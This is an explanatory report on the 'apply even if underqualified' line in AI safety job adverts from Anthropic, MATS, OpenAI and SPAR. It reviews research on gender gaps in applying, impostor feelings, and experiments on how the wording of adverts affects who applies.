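# The advice to apply even if you feel underqualified in AI safety hiring

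## What does the advice say, and why do employers give it?

Organisations that hire for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, often tell candidates to apply even if they lack some of the qualifications in the advert. The AI company Anthropic prints this advice in its job postings. MATS, a selective research fellowship that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors, gave it for years in its calls for applicants, and staff of the careers charity 80,000 Hours defend it. In an advert, the advice usually takes up a sentence or two, which this report calls the encouragement line.

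People who repeat the advice tend to treat three separate claims as one: that some groups hold back from applying more than equally able people do, that an encouraging sentence corrects this, and that a hesitant person gains by applying. Any of them could be true while the others are false. For example, an employer's encouragement might address a real reluctance but change nobody's mind, or it might attract many extra applicants who would have done better to spend the time on something else.

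Anthropic gives the fullest version of this advice. In a London posting for a research engineer in Alignment Science, its team for studying the risks of powerful future systems, it urges readers to "apply even if you do not believe you meet every single qualification". It says that not all strong candidates will meet every qualification. It also says research shows that people from under-represented groups are "more prone to experiencing imposter syndrome" and more likely to think their applications are weak, so it urges readers not to rule themselves out too early. Finally, it thinks representation on its staff matters even more because AI systems like its own have "enormous social and ethical implications".

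The remark about strong candidates concerns the gap between the listed qualifications and the bar, meaning the ability a person actually needs to get the job. Anthropic is in a good position to know about that gap because it sees whom it hires. Its general hiring page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, reports that about half of the company's technical staff had no machine-learning experience when they joined, and that about half have PhDs, while plenty of others never went to college. So a missing credential doesn't rule an applicant out. The bar may still be high, because people hired without machine-learning experience may have been outstanding at something else.

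The appeal to research is harder to assess because Anthropic names no study. Its claim also covers under-represented groups in general, while much of the research on who applies compares women with men, so good evidence about women would support only part of the claim. The reasoning also assumes that impostor feelings, which are persistent doubts about one's own competence despite evidence of it, keep able people from applying. A person can have these doubts and apply anyway.

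Representation is a different kind of reason because it concerns what Anthropic wants from its staff rather than any one reader's chances of being hired. A reader could agree with it and still wonder whether to apply.

Anthropic has barely changed this wording. The same paragraph appears in an older, undated advert, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, and in *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025), which Anthropic last updated on its job board on 21 August 2026. Some copies on other sites differ. The jobs site Mediabistro's copy of Anthropic's *SEO Lead* lacks the clause about research, but other standard sentences in it are also shorter, so the site probably made the cut rather than Anthropic.

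The paragraph is also stock text that appears word for word in both Anthropic's alignment postings and its posting for *Technical Recruiter, Specialized*, a non-research job. A candidate therefore cannot learn from it how far the actual bar for a particular job falls below the listed qualifications.

In its London posting, Anthropic lists several qualifications under "You may be a good fit if you": significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, some experience of empirical AI research, some familiarity with technical safety research, and a few matters of temperament, such as picking up slack outside one's job description. Under "Strong candidates may also", it lists published papers, work with language models and reinforcement learning, and experience with large shared codebases. A third list, of things candidates "need not have", includes 100% of the skills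 the job needs and formal education credentials. The San Francisco counterpart, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, has the same three lists.

Further down, though, Anthropic requires at least a bachelor's degree in a related field "or equivalent experience". Only that last phrase makes the requirement consistent with the list above it. Other conditions in the London posting are firm. Candidates must be based in London at least a quarter of the time, and all interviews are in Python. The same page that invites people to apply without meeting everything on the list also warns that, because Anthropic is giving priority to its San Francisco teams, London applicants may hear nothing back unless it sees "an unusually strong fit".

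### MATS, OpenAI and SPAR

In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS described its ideal applicant as someone who knows the safety research landscape about as well as a person who has finished an introductory course, has either done technical research (generally at postgraduate level) or has a background suited to AI governance, and strongly wants a career in the field. MATS asked people to apply even if they "do not meet all of these criteria", but for a different reason: several past fellows had applied without strong expectations and got in.

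MATS, then called SERI MATS, used an early version of the sentence in autumn 2022, addressing people who "do not entirely meet these criteria". It had adopted the later wording by its call for summer 2023 and used it again for summer 2025. By January 2026, it had changed "scholars" to "fellows" and dropped the exclamation mark.

MATS's later calls for applications, for autumn 2026 and winter 2027, dropped both the description of the ideal applicant and the invitation to people who fall short of it. MATS still said it was looking for "talent that traditional pipelines might overlook", and it welcomed technical researchers who have no machine-learning experience but can show strong reasoning and research potential. Its programme page, *Autumn 2026*, adds that people of all backgrounds and levels of experience may apply. MATS still gives similar advice in the advert for its Residency, a separate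 scheme for longer-term research, where it tells people who are unsure whether they fit to apply or to email first.

The "several past fellows" who applied to MATS with low expectations are weak evidence for the advice. People can have low expectations and still meet every criterion, so the example does not quite fit. MATS also did not say how many others applied with low expectations and were rejected, and there must be many, since it accepts only about 4–7% of applicants. Individual success stories have the same limitation. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, for example, is by someone with no machine-learning experience who won a place in the autumn 2026 round and now advises others to apply even if they don't feel qualified. Such cases show that people like this can get in, but not how often they do.

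OpenAI's *Interview guide* describes the company as "not credential-driven" and says it hopes to find both established experts and people with "high potential", defined as those who have shown they can get up to speed quickly in a new domain and produce results. Its careers page, *Develop safe, beneficial AI systems*, invites people from a wide range of disciplines and advertises a six-month Residency for researchers and engineers who do not currently work on AI. *Residency 2025*, OpenAI's advert for an earlier round, comes closest to telling people to apply even if they feel underqualified. It encourages people with an unconventional educational background to apply and sets no formal education requirement, but it does require extreme proficiency in programming and real comfort with advanced mathematics.

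In its interview guide, careers page and Residency advert, OpenAI relaxes its demand for credentials but not for skill. None of the three includes a general assurance like Anthropic's to people who don't meet every listed requirement. OpenAI follows a similar pattern in at least one safety job advert, *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*. It wants people eager to work on agent safety "even if your prior work was outside safety or alignment", but it also wants demonstrated strength in research or engineering and excellent technical execution.

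SPAR, a research programme that matches mentees to mentors' projects, gives more cautious advice. Its *Advice for applying* says that mentors often want very specific expertise, such as economics, a particular programming language or experience of fine-tuning models, and that brilliant applicants may miss out because their skills do not match. SPAR therefore tells people to concentrate on projects where they already have strong experience, and to consider the less popular ones, since its most popular project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications. This advice is more about where to apply than whether to, but it suggests that listed qualifications are sometimes real requirements rather than a wish list, as they may be for a three-month project that needs an economist.

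### Self-doubt and unusual backgrounds

Employers say this advice has two aims. The first is to correct self-selection, in which people's own decisions about whether to apply shape the applicant pool before anyone reads a CV. The second is to reach able people with unusual backgrounds.

These are easy to confuse, and they call for different remedies. An engineer might have five of the six things on Anthropic's list and assume that everybody else has six. She has a conventional background but is wrong about the competition, so reassurance might help her. A confident physicist who has never trained a neural network might suppose that safety teams hire only machine-learning specialists. He doesn't need reassurance about his talents, but he does need a plain statement of what the job does and doesn't require, so that he knows the employer will consider physicists. OpenAI's pages are mostly aimed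 at people like the physicist, as are the recent MATS calls. Anthropic tries to address both.

In Anthropic's fellowship for people moving into safety research, the two aims merged over time. In its call for the first cohort, with a deadline in January 2025, Anthropic argued that the field needs a broader pool of researchers and that many talented engineers are interested but unsure how to make the move. It included a short line of encouragement and particularly invited under-represented groups to apply, but made no claim about research findings. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) was using the full standard paragraph, including the mention of impostor feelings, in an advert that the investment firm Index Ventures reposted. It also offered support to promising technical people "regardless of previous experience".

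That phrase needs to be read carefully, because the same advert asks for fluent Python and a strong technical background in computer science, mathematics or physics. USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice for engineering students at the University of Southern California, states the requirements more usefully for the round starting in January 2027. Applicants need strong Python but don't need a PhD, previous machine-learning experience or published papers.

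### The rule for deciding whether to apply

Whether an encouragement line ought to change anyone's behaviour depends on what the decision to apply involves. Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni (2021), in *When to Apply?*, a study of how men and women make that decision, write it as an inequality. A person should apply if

P·A1 + (1 − P)·A0 − c ≥ A

P is the person's own estimate of their chance of success. A1 is the payoff from applying and getting the post, A0 is the payoff from applying and being rejected, c is the cost of applying, and A is the value of not applying. The rule assumes the person is neutral about risk; someone who dislikes risk will want a higher P before applying.

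A rejected applicant often carries on as before, so A0 equals A and the rule simplifies to P ≥ c/(A1 − A). Suppose the post is worth 200 hours of effort more to someone than their present situation, and the application takes four hours. They should apply if they think their chance is at least 2%. If rejection also hurts, and they would spend two hours to avoid that hurt, the threshold rises to just under 3%. Even a small chance can therefore justify a short application for a post that someone badly wants.

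Employers can change several of these quantities. MATS reduced c for the summer 2026 round by shortening its form, which most people now finish in one or two hours. It also keeps A0 close to A by not holding earlier failed applications against anyone and by routinely accepting people after several attempts. Anthropic lets rejected candidates reapply after 12 months, or sooner if their skills or experience have materially changed. Someone who expects to be a somewhat stronger candidate in six months, but applies now and is rejected, could therefore lose the chance to apply then, as well as the hours spent on the form.

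An encouragement line affects P, the applicant's estimate of her chance of success, without changing the costs or payoffs of applying. Coffman and colleagues split P into two beliefs, one about the applicant's ability and one about the bar. They assume that P rises, or at least never falls, as her believed ability increases relative to the believed bar. Suppose the true bar is 65 on a 100-point ability scale. An engineer whose ability is 70 should apply, but she won't if she knows the bar and underrates herself at 60. She also won't apply if she rates herself correctly but infers from a long list of qualifications that the bar must be 80.

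Anthropic's statement mainly affects how high she thinks the bar is. Learning that strong candidates don't all meet every qualification gives her a reason to lower her estimate from 80. The clause about impostor feelings is aimed at her opinion of herself, but it gives her much less reason to change it, because she learns only that self-doubt is common in some groups, not whether her own doubts are mistaken.

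An encouragement line gives people a reason to lower their estimate of the bar but no indication of how far to lower it. Coffman and colleagues point out that clear information about the bar makes people who believe they are above it more willing to apply, or at least no less willing, and gives those who now see that they are below it no new reason to apply. With only a general assurance, an applicant whose ability is 50 can lower his estimate of the bar from 80 to 50 and send an application that has no real chance.

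## Do women and under-represented groups hold back more than equally qualified men?

Most people who say that women hold back from applying cite the statistic that men apply for a job when they meet 60% of the listed qualifications, but women only when they meet 100%. Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior executive at Facebook, spread it through her book *Lean In*, where she credited an internal report at Hewlett-Packard. If it were true, no woman who met only nine of ten listed qualifications would apply.

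In *Anecdata, or how McKinsey's story became Sheryl Sandberg's fact* (2014), Curt Rice describes his attempt to find the research behind Sandberg's figures. She had taken them from an article in *The McKinsey Quarterly*, the consultancy's magazine. The article mentioned "internal research at HP" but gave no source. Rice asked on the Facebook page for *Lean In* and contacted both Hewlett-Packard and the article's authors. One of them, Georges Desvaux, replied that the claim came from confidential interviews with senior executives at many companies, including Hewlett-Packard, and that he had no access to the company's document.

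Rice suspected that the statistic began with an executive's remark about how hard it was to get women to apply for senior posts. A real report may exist, but nobody outside the company can say how many people it covered, what they were asked, or whether it compared men and women with the same qualifications. Rice still thought that men and women probably do have different thresholds for applying. He objected to a number that nobody could check, and he thought the 100% figure should have made people suspicious from the start, since it implies that no woman ever applies when she is 95% sure of herself.

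### Reasons for not applying

Mohr (2014), in *Why Women Don't Apply for Jobs Unless They're 100% Qualified*, took the Hewlett-Packard figures on trust but doubted the usual explanation, which is that women lack confidence. She asked over a thousand people, mostly American professionals, to think of a job they had decided not to apply for because they didn't meet all the qualifications, and to say why they hadn't applied. These were their main reasons:

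| Main reason for not applying | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the employer wouldn't hire them, and didn't want to waste time and energy | 41% | 46% |
| Thought the employer wouldn't hire them, and didn't want to risk failing | 22% | 13% |
| Were following the guidelines about who should apply | 15% | 8% |
| Didn't think they could do the job well | 10% | 12% |

Few women or men said they held back mainly because they doubted they could do the job well. Mohr calls this the rarest reason for both groups, although by her figures even fewer men said they were following the guidelines. Many more people had treated the listed qualifications as binding, and Mohr concluded that women need better information about how hiring works more than they need confidence. In the terms of Coffman and colleagues' rule, beliefs about the bar, rather than about their own ability, mostly held these people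 back. If so, Anthropic's remark that strong candidates don't all meet every qualification should help more than its remark about impostor syndrome.

Everyone who answered the survey had held back at least once, a limitation that people who quote it tend to miss. The percentages describe why people hold back, so they can't be used to compare how often women and men do it.

Mohr also asked people to explain their decisions after the event. Salwender and Stahlberg, two German psychologists whose own studies are discussed below, doubt that people can or will report low confidence accurately. The answers overlap, because someone who expects an employer to turn her down may expect it because she thinks poorly of her own abilities, and she would still pick one of the top two rows. Mohr did not check whether the employers would have hired any of these people, so some of the 41% may have been right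 that applying would waste their time.

### Comparing people with the same qualifications

LinkedIn's 2019 report on how women find jobs comes closer to showing what people actually do. According to the summary in *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts* (Nicks, Gesiarz and colleagues, 2022), women and men on the site viewed similar numbers of jobs, but women were less likely to apply, including for posts more senior than their current one. When women did apply, they were more likely than men to get the job. This could be because women wait for jobs they are fully qualified or overqualified for, but it could also be because the women on the site were better candidates or employers preferred them. Choosing between these explanations requires data on how qualified everyone was.

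Nicks and colleagues at the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation that began inside the British government, set out to measure this. They recruited 11,172 adults who were looking for a job, had recently looked or expected to look within two years. They excluded 704 who claimed more years of work than they could have done since age 13, leaving 10,468. Each person read an advert for a hypothetical job that called for leadership, communication, problem-solving, time management and teamwork, and rated how likely they were to apply on a scale from 1 to 7.

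Participants then said how often they had done each of 70 workplace experiences, from emailing colleagues to speaking to a large outside audience. The measure of qualifications was the share of the 70 that a person had done, and men and women scored about the same on it.

Men were slightly more willing to apply than women with similar records. Counting a rating of 6 or 7 as a yes, Nicks and colleagues report that men would apply if they met 52.1% of the qualifications and women if they met 55.7%. The difference of 3.6 percentage points is more informative than either figure, because the figures appear to be averages for the people who said yes, and many people below those averages also said yes. The figures are also shares of the 70 experiences, while the 60% and 100% in the popular claim are shares of the requirements in an advert.

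The difference also shrinks as people's qualifications rise. If s is the share of the 70 experiences that a person has had, from 0 to 1, the statistical model that Nicks and colleagues fitted implies that

men's willingness − women's willingness = 0.265 − 0.373s

in points on the seven-point scale. Among people with 30% of the experiences, men come out about 0.15 points ahead. Among people with half of them the lead is 0.08 points, and it disappears at about 71%. When Nicks and colleagues split the sample into a more qualified and a less qualified half, they found a gender gap only in the less qualified half.

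In this experiment, strong women were no more likely than strong men to stay away, which weakens the case for expecting an encouragement line to bring in strong women who would otherwise not apply. If the less qualified women had applied at the same rate as the less qualified men, the employer would mostly have gained applicants with weaker records.

Employers could fairly reply that the encouragement line is addressed to people who fall short of the listed requirements, which is the group where the gap appears, and that some of them are good enough to hire. Someone in the bottom half for general workplace experience may still be able to do the job, and Nicks and colleagues worry about the gap because people often advance by getting jobs slightly beyond their current level. But no real employer judged the participants in their study, so nobody knows how many of the less qualified women were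 worth hiring.

In looking for the source of the gap, Nicks and colleagues found that less qualified men rated themselves higher than similarly qualified women did on meeting the requirements overall. When participants rated themselves on each requirement separately, women's ratings were slightly higher than men's. The researchers could not establish whether the men were overrating themselves or the women were underrating themselves, but they lean towards male overconfidence, partly because women's willingness to apply tracked their measured experience more closely. If they are right, the men hold the mistaken beliefs, and urging everyone to apply anyway is poorly suited to correcting them.

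Nicks and colleagues suggest that employers prompt applicants to consider the requirements one by one, and state how many of them a candidate can realistically lack. That would be much more informative than a general assurance, but they didn't test it. They tested three ways of wording the requirements. Participants found the version with specific behaviours no clearer than the vaguer ones, so the experiment couldn't show whether clarity narrows the gap.

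The bigger weakness is that participants could apply with just a click. Someone who would hesitate to spend a weekend on an application form has no reason to hesitate over that, so the gap could be larger for real jobs. The advert also asked only for general skills. Nicks and colleagues avoided hard requirements, such as a particular degree, that are common in AI safety adverts.

### No robust gap in Germany

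Salwender and Stahlberg (2024), in *Do women only apply when they are 100% qualified*, found even less support for the popular claim. In the first of four German studies, they gave 289 students an advert for a place to write a thesis at a media design company, along with a CV that met either six or all ten of the listed qualifications. The students imagined that the CV was their own and said whether they would apply. They were keener with the full match, and this was equally true of men and women. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data, favoured by nearly five to one the hypothesis that men and women are equally sensitive to how well their qualifications fit.

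Because people may not care much about an imaginary CV, the 807 participants in the other three studies read an advert, said whether they would apply themselves, and afterwards ticked which of its ten qualifications they had. This time qualification fit seemed to matter more to women. Its correlation with willingness to apply was 0.30 for women and 0.08 for men, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the pattern was inconsistent across studies, and the Bayesian analysis found almost equal evidence for and against a gender difference.

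Among people who met at least 70% of the qualifications, Salwender and Stahlberg found that women were keener to apply than men. Below that level, where women are commonly thought to hold back more than men, they found no clear difference.

Salwender and Stahlberg found a more consistent gap when they dropped the advert and asked people what percentage of the qualifications they would need to apply for a job that interested them. Women said about 76% on average and men 73%. They then pooled 11 such results, including those of Lee, who had found 79% for women and 72% for men, and of Brown, who had failed to replicate Lee's finding. The pooled difference was 0.31 standard deviations, which means that if answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would name a higher figure than a randomly chosen man about 59% of the time.

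To explain why women want to be better prepared but are no less willing to apply, Salwender and Stahlberg suggest that women face a higher psychological hurdle and overcome it. Alternatively, someone asked to name a percentage may be describing the kind of applicant she thinks she is, which may have little to do with how she reacts to an actual advert.

Most of the participants in these studies were students, and Salwender and Stahlberg deliberately chose jobs that were neither typically male nor typically female. They accept that a gap might appear in male-dominated fields where more is at stake. Coffman and colleagues found that qualified women were less likely than similarly qualified men to apply for work that people associate with men. That is probably the more relevant comparison for AI research, so the German studies are not good evidence that women never hold back.

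### Impostor feelings

Anthropic bases its argument on its claim about impostor feelings in under-represented groups, not on the 60% and 100% figures. The psychologists Pauline Clance and Suzanne Imes first described impostor feelings in 1978, among high-achieving women. Researchers now usually measure these feelings with a 20-item questionnaire.

On average, women score higher than men on measures of impostor syndrome. Dolan (2024), in *Meta-analysis of 108 studies confirms women experience impostor syndrome more frequently*, reports that Price, Holcomb and Payne combined studies of more than 42,000 people and found a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time. The difference has stayed the same size for four decades. It is smaller in business than in academic settings, and about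 half as large in Asia as in Europe and North America.

Earlier reviewers had found the evidence much more divided. In *Prevalence, Predictors, and Treatment of Impostor Syndrome*, Bravata, Watts and colleagues (2019) counted 16 studies in which women scored significantly higher than men and 17 that showed no difference. Price told Dolan that many of the studies were too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.27, a researcher needs a little over 200 women and as many men, and several of the reviewed studies had barely 100 participants in total. Counting significant results will therefore understate a small but real difference.

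However, Tewfik, Yip and Martin reviewed 316 articles and books and concluded that women and men have impostor thoughts at similar rates, according to MIT Sloan's *New research debunks 4 myths about 'impostor syndrome'*. The University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, where Martin works, describes the same review more cautiously. It says the evidence is mixed, with differences in some settings, such as medical school, but no clear difference among working professionals. *Validation of the Impostor Phenomenon among Managers* (Rohrmann, Bechtoldt and Leonhardt, 2016) also found no difference between women and men among 242 people in leadership positions, although that sample is too small to rule out a difference of 0.27. Anthropic's claim is therefore better supported for women finishing a doctorate than for women with ten years in industry.

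For ethnic minorities, the evidence is much thinner. Bravata and colleagues describe rates as particularly high among minority groups, yet the American studies they list contradict one another:

- Cokley and colleagues found in 2013 that Asian American students had stronger impostor feelings than Black or Latino students, but in 2017 they found no difference between the three groups.
- Castro, Jones and Mirsalimi found more impostor feelings among white graduate students than among Black ones.
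- Villwock and colleagues classed 30% of white and Asian medical students as having impostor syndrome, against 73% of students from other groups.

Bravata and colleagues did not combine these results into an overall effect size. They warn that the questionnaires may not be valid for minorities because few non-white people took part in the studies that set their norms. Tewfik and colleagues found no definitive pattern for marginalised groups either.

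The best support for Anthropic's wording comes from a study of American academics, summarised in the University of Edinburgh's *Women and early-career academics more likely to feel like "impostors"*. In disciplines that prize brilliance, women were more likely to feel like impostors, especially women from under-represented racial and ethnic groups. AI research may well be that kind of discipline. The finding concerns only women in particular fields, though.

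### From self-doubt to not applying

Researchers have hardly studied whether impostor feelings stop able people from applying, though Anthropic's reasoning assumes they do. *Is Impostor Phenomenon an Impostrous Construct* (Jimenez, 2024) combined 301 samples totalling 82,438 participants, but the outcomes it examined were well-being at work, job performance and academic performance. Price told Dolan that no studies yet show that the gender difference affects women's success, and that some self-doubt is probably useful.

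Neureiter and Traut-Mattausch (2016), in *An Inner Barrier to Career Development*, come closest. They surveyed 212 students and 110 working professionals in separate studies, and found that people with stronger impostor feelings planned their careers less, strove less for higher positions and were less motivated to lead. Such people probably apply for fewer ambitious jobs, but the study did not count applications. The paper says impostor feelings "decreased" ambition, but a survey of this kind can't establish the direction of cause, and someone whose career has stalled might well start to feel like a fraud. Tewfik adds, in MIT Sloan's account, that people who answer one question about themselves gloomily tend to answer the next one gloomily too, which can make two unrelated problems look connected.

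Salwender and Stahlberg tested a similar argument in their first study, with self-esteem in place of impostor feelings. The women reported lower self-esteem than the men, and people with lower self-esteem were somewhat less willing to apply. Even so, the women were slightly more willing to apply than the men, and there was no significant difference between women and men when the CV met only six of the ten qualifications.

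## Does the wording of an advert change who applies?

Even if able people hold back for no good reason, a sentence in an advert may not change their minds. An employer could test this directly with a field experiment. It would randomly show half the visitors to its jobs page the usual advert and the other half the same advert without the line encouraging people to apply, then compare who applied and who got hired.

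Nobody seems to have published a test of whether encouraging people to apply even if they feel underqualified changes who applies. A company like Anthropic could probably run one easily, because it uses the same paragraph of encouragement in many adverts. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on similar messages or on other parts of an advert.

### Messages that urge people to apply

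*Can Stereotype Reactance Prompt Women to Compete?* reports an experiment with 4,245 users of AboveBoard, a job site for executives. Each woman saw one of two banners, whose text appears in Becker's Hospital Review's *Gender gap reminders prompt women to seek leadership roles*. The first said that people often underuse job resources. The second said that women are less likely than equally qualified men to enter competitions, such as applying for jobs, and that this gives men an advantage. Women who saw the second banner submitted over 20% more applications that day than those who saw the first.

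Both banners ended by telling women to apply for every job they found interesting, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a fact about women and men, not the effect of encouragement. The researchers think the fact worked by provoking defiance. Anthropic's remark about impostor syndrome might do the same, but a woman who reads that people like her often doubt themselves may just recognise the description, because it gives her less to defy than the news that men are getting ahead of her.

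Bohnet, Chai and colleagues, in *Closing the Gender Gap in Re-Applications for Senior Roles*, tested something closer to plain encouragement. They followed 1,386 people who had been rejected in the final round for senior posts at a large public employer in Australia. One group heard nothing more, as was the employer's normal practice. A second group received an email a few days after the rejection. It said that fewer than one in five applicants got as far as they had, that most people apply several times before they succeed, and that the employer would like them to apply again. A third group received the email and then a phone call from a member of the personnel staff, who pointed out suitable vacancies. The caller also told women, but not men, that the employer was committed to having more women in senior roles.

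| Applied for another senior role within six months | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 41.0% | 59.5% |
| Email | 45.4% | 50.9% |
| Email and phone call | 51.9% | 54.1% |

The email alone closed most of the gap between women and men, but mainly because fewer men reapplied. The share of women who reapplied rose by 4.4 points, which could easily be chance. With the phone call, it rose by 10.9 points, which is less likely to be chance.

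The experiment was too small to show that encouragement by email fails while personal attention works. The email's true effect on women could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 15, and the 6.5-point difference between the email and the phone call could also be due to chance. The call combined vacancies, personal contact and a stated commitment, so nobody knows which mattered most.

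The men's reaction should worry employers who put an encouragement line in their adverts. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that men may have taken the email for a generic message to all applicants and expected fiercer competition next time. The line in an advert is generic, so a reader who thinks about how many others are reading it could reasonably lower her estimate of her own chances. The Australian employer also had grounds for encouraging these people because it had assessed them and put them in the final round, whereas someone writing an advert knows nothing about the reader.

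### Shorter lists at Uber

In *Words matter*, Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein (2024) changed the list of qualifications instead of adding a message. They randomly assigned 60,000 people to see one of two versions of the adverts for over 600 corporate jobs at Uber. According to Abraham's plan for the experiment, *Job Credentials in the Labor Market* (2018), she deleted optional credentials, such as "PhD preferred", and adjectives, such as "excellent" before "coding skills", and reworded vague demands like "think like your enemy". Recruiters could not easily tell which version an applicant had seen.

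The edited adverts drew 7% more applications, with similar increases among men and women. So long lists do put some people off, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that they put off women in particular. If women took optional items more literally than men, deleting those items should have increased applications from women more than from men.

The edits also drew in less skilled women and put off some highly skilled women who would have responded to the original adverts. The additional men came from across the range of skill, including the top. Abraham reported in an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Essays in Labor Economics* (2020), that women who applied through the original adverts were more likely than men to have graduate degrees, and that the edited adverts removed this difference. She described this as closing the gender skill gap, though the original gap was in women's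 favour.

It isn't clear why skilled women stayed away. One possibility is that a woman with a doctorate reads "PhD preferred" as a sign that the employer will value hers. If so, the encouragement line has an advantage over a shorter list, because it keeps the items that attract strong candidates while making clear to everyone else that they are not compulsory. But it may also have less effect, because Uber's applicants never saw the deleted items, whereas Anthropic's have to read the whole list and then believe a sentence saying that not every item is required.

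### Stating the bar

Coffman and colleagues tried making adverts more exact. A separate study of theirs suggests that people disagree about how qualified applicants need to be. They asked about 200 people, mostly Harvard undergraduates, to rate how well qualified a typical Harvard undergraduate would be for various real jobs. Men's ratings averaged 6.55 out of 10 and women's 5.68. Because the question was about other people, the difference is hard to attribute to women's self-doubt. The women seem to have thought the jobs were harder for anyone to get.

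For the field experiment in *Whether to Apply*, Coffman and colleagues acted as an employer on Upwork, a website for freelancers. They invited 1,083 people who displayed a score for a test of management or analytical skills to apply for one of two writing jobs, each of which would take about an hour. The intermediate job paid $70 and the expert job paid $150.

All the freelancers read that the employer wanted expertise "demonstrated through education, past work experience, and test scores". One group read only that. A second group also read that most successful applicants for the expert job would probably have a test score above a stated figure, either 3.75 or 4.05 out of 5 depending on the test. The third group instead read an invitation to apply if they had such a score. Just under a quarter of the freelancers had one.

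*Why clear job descriptions matter for gender equality* (World Economic Forum, 2024) reports that 6% of qualified women and 22% of qualified men applied for the expert job when the advert was vague. When the advert invited people with the score to apply, 29% of qualified women applied, while the rate for qualified men barely changed. Describing the score without inviting people to apply raised the rate for qualified women by about 10 percentage points, which could be chance. Nicks and colleagues had found a gender gap only among less qualified people, but their imaginary job called for general skills, whereas management and analysis are fields that people associate with men.

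The invitation also made women who lacked the score less likely to apply for the expert job, by about 9 percentage points. Coffman and colleagues could not tell whether it discouraged men who lacked the score as much.

These results come from very few people. Only about 100 of the women had the required score, so roughly 33 of them saw each version of the advert, and the rise from 6% to 29% is the difference between about two applicants and about ten. Still, the effect on the pool would be large if it held up. By the same rough arithmetic, two of the roughly 22 women who applied for the expert job after seeing the vague advert had the score, compared with ten of the roughly 17 who applied after seeing the invitation.

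Coffman and colleagues repeated the test on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The registration for *Whether to Apply* (2021) lists a final sample of 2,243, with at least 142 people in every combination of sex, qualification and wording. When the advert was vague, 42% of qualified women and 56% of qualified men applied for the better job. When it stated a score, the rate for qualified women rose to as much as 62%. Qualified men also became more likely to apply, so this larger experiment is better evidence that clear adverts attract qualified people than that they close the gap between women and men.

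In an earlier experiment on Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, stating the bar raised qualified women's estimates of their chances and removed the gap between their estimates and men's, but it had no detectable effect on their willingness to apply. Coffman and colleagues suspect that the setting partly explains this, since many participants disliked having their pay depend on a stranger's decision. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that people who become more hopeful about their chances will apply.

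A stated score can attract some readers and deter others because each can compare it with her own, which a general assurance doesn't allow. The version that worked best on Upwork also encouraged people to apply, but unlike Anthropic's line, it specified whom it was inviting. Coffman and colleagues think an explicit invitation may reassure people who worry about whether it is proper to apply. This would fit the respondents in Mohr's survey who didn't apply because they were following the guidelines.

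### Other things an advert can mention

Employers can also change who applies by giving information unrelated to the hiring bar. In *The More you Know*, an experiment covering two million people and 100,000 job postings, Gee showed job seekers how many people had already started an application for each job. Seeing this number made people 2–5% more likely to start or finish an application, and it increased the number of women who applied. The 2–5% increase is not far below the effect of Uber's edits, although Gee removed no requirements and added no encouragement to apply.

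In *How to Attract Talent?*, Pinger and Thon (2025) worked with a technology firm to vary which benefits of the job its adverts highlighted. Highlighting career advancement brought in more male applicants, including well-qualified ones, for entry-level posts and led to more interview invitations. Highlighting flexibility increased applications from both women and men. An employer worried about who applies may therefore gain as much by describing the job better as by reassuring people about their chances.

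Anthropic also says in its paragraph that representation matters to it, so the paragraph is partly a diversity statement. Experiments on such statements have produced conflicting results. In *Increasing Workplace Diversity*, Flory, Leibbrandt and colleagues varied the recruiting materials of a large financial company. When the company signalled an explicit interest in diversity, interest among racial minority candidates more than doubled, and they became more likely to apply and to be successful. The effects on gender balance were generally not significant. In an online experiment with 3,736 people in Spain and Germany, Orlandi and colleagues found that equal-opportunity statements aimed at women made women more likely to apply for the better-paid of two management jobs.

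Other statements have backfired. BehaviourWorks Australia's *How job ads affect diversity* describes research in which minority candidates were 25% less likely to apply when an advert included an equal-opportunity statement, and the effect was stronger among better-qualified people. BehaviourWorks attributes this to people's dislike of feeling singled out for their race or gender. If that is the reason, Anthropic's wording carries some risk, because it tells members of under-represented groups both that the company wants them and that they are prone to a particular kind of self-doubt. But Flory and colleagues' result suggests that minority candidates can respond very well to an employer that plainly wants them.

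More applications from women may not lead to more women in the job, either. In *Distorted Signals and Evaluator Bias*, Fleischman and Saxena (2025) studied a non-profit firm in Malawi that was hiring one field officer in each of 59 areas. Its ordinary advert said that women were "welcome and encouraged to apply" and that four out of five field officers had found it easier than expected to earn the community's respect. In 29 areas, the researchers changed the advert to give this figure separately for women and men, and it was the same for both.

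The number of women applying may have risen slightly, and their objective skills were no different, yet the firm hired fewer women in those areas. Fleischman and Saxena think the new advert led less qualified women to put more effort into showing soft skills, for instance by listing two references. They suggest that staff gave these signs too much weight when assessing women, and so shortlisted weaker candidates who then did badly in the tests and interviews. This explanation is tentative because there were only 59 posts to fill. But an employer that judged the advert only by its applicant pool would have missed the fall in the number of women hired.

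### A better list instead

The experiments on clearer adverts support the criticism that the encouragement line is an excuse for a badly written list. An employer that knows good candidates often lack some of the listed qualifications could remove those qualifications. The Behavioural Insights Team advises employers to list a requirement only if they would reject an applicant who didn't meet it. If Anthropic followed that advice, it would delete everything under "Strong candidates may also" and much of what it lists under "You may be a good fit".

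Uber lost some of its strongest female applicants when it deleted the optional items from its adverts, which is a reason for caution. Employers can also reasonably reply that a team looking for varied talent has no single set of requirements to state. A safety team might hire one person for years of engineering and another for a physics doctorate and an unusual research idea. If it demanded five years of machine learning, it would lose the physicist, the kind of person it hopes to reach with the line encouraging people to apply.

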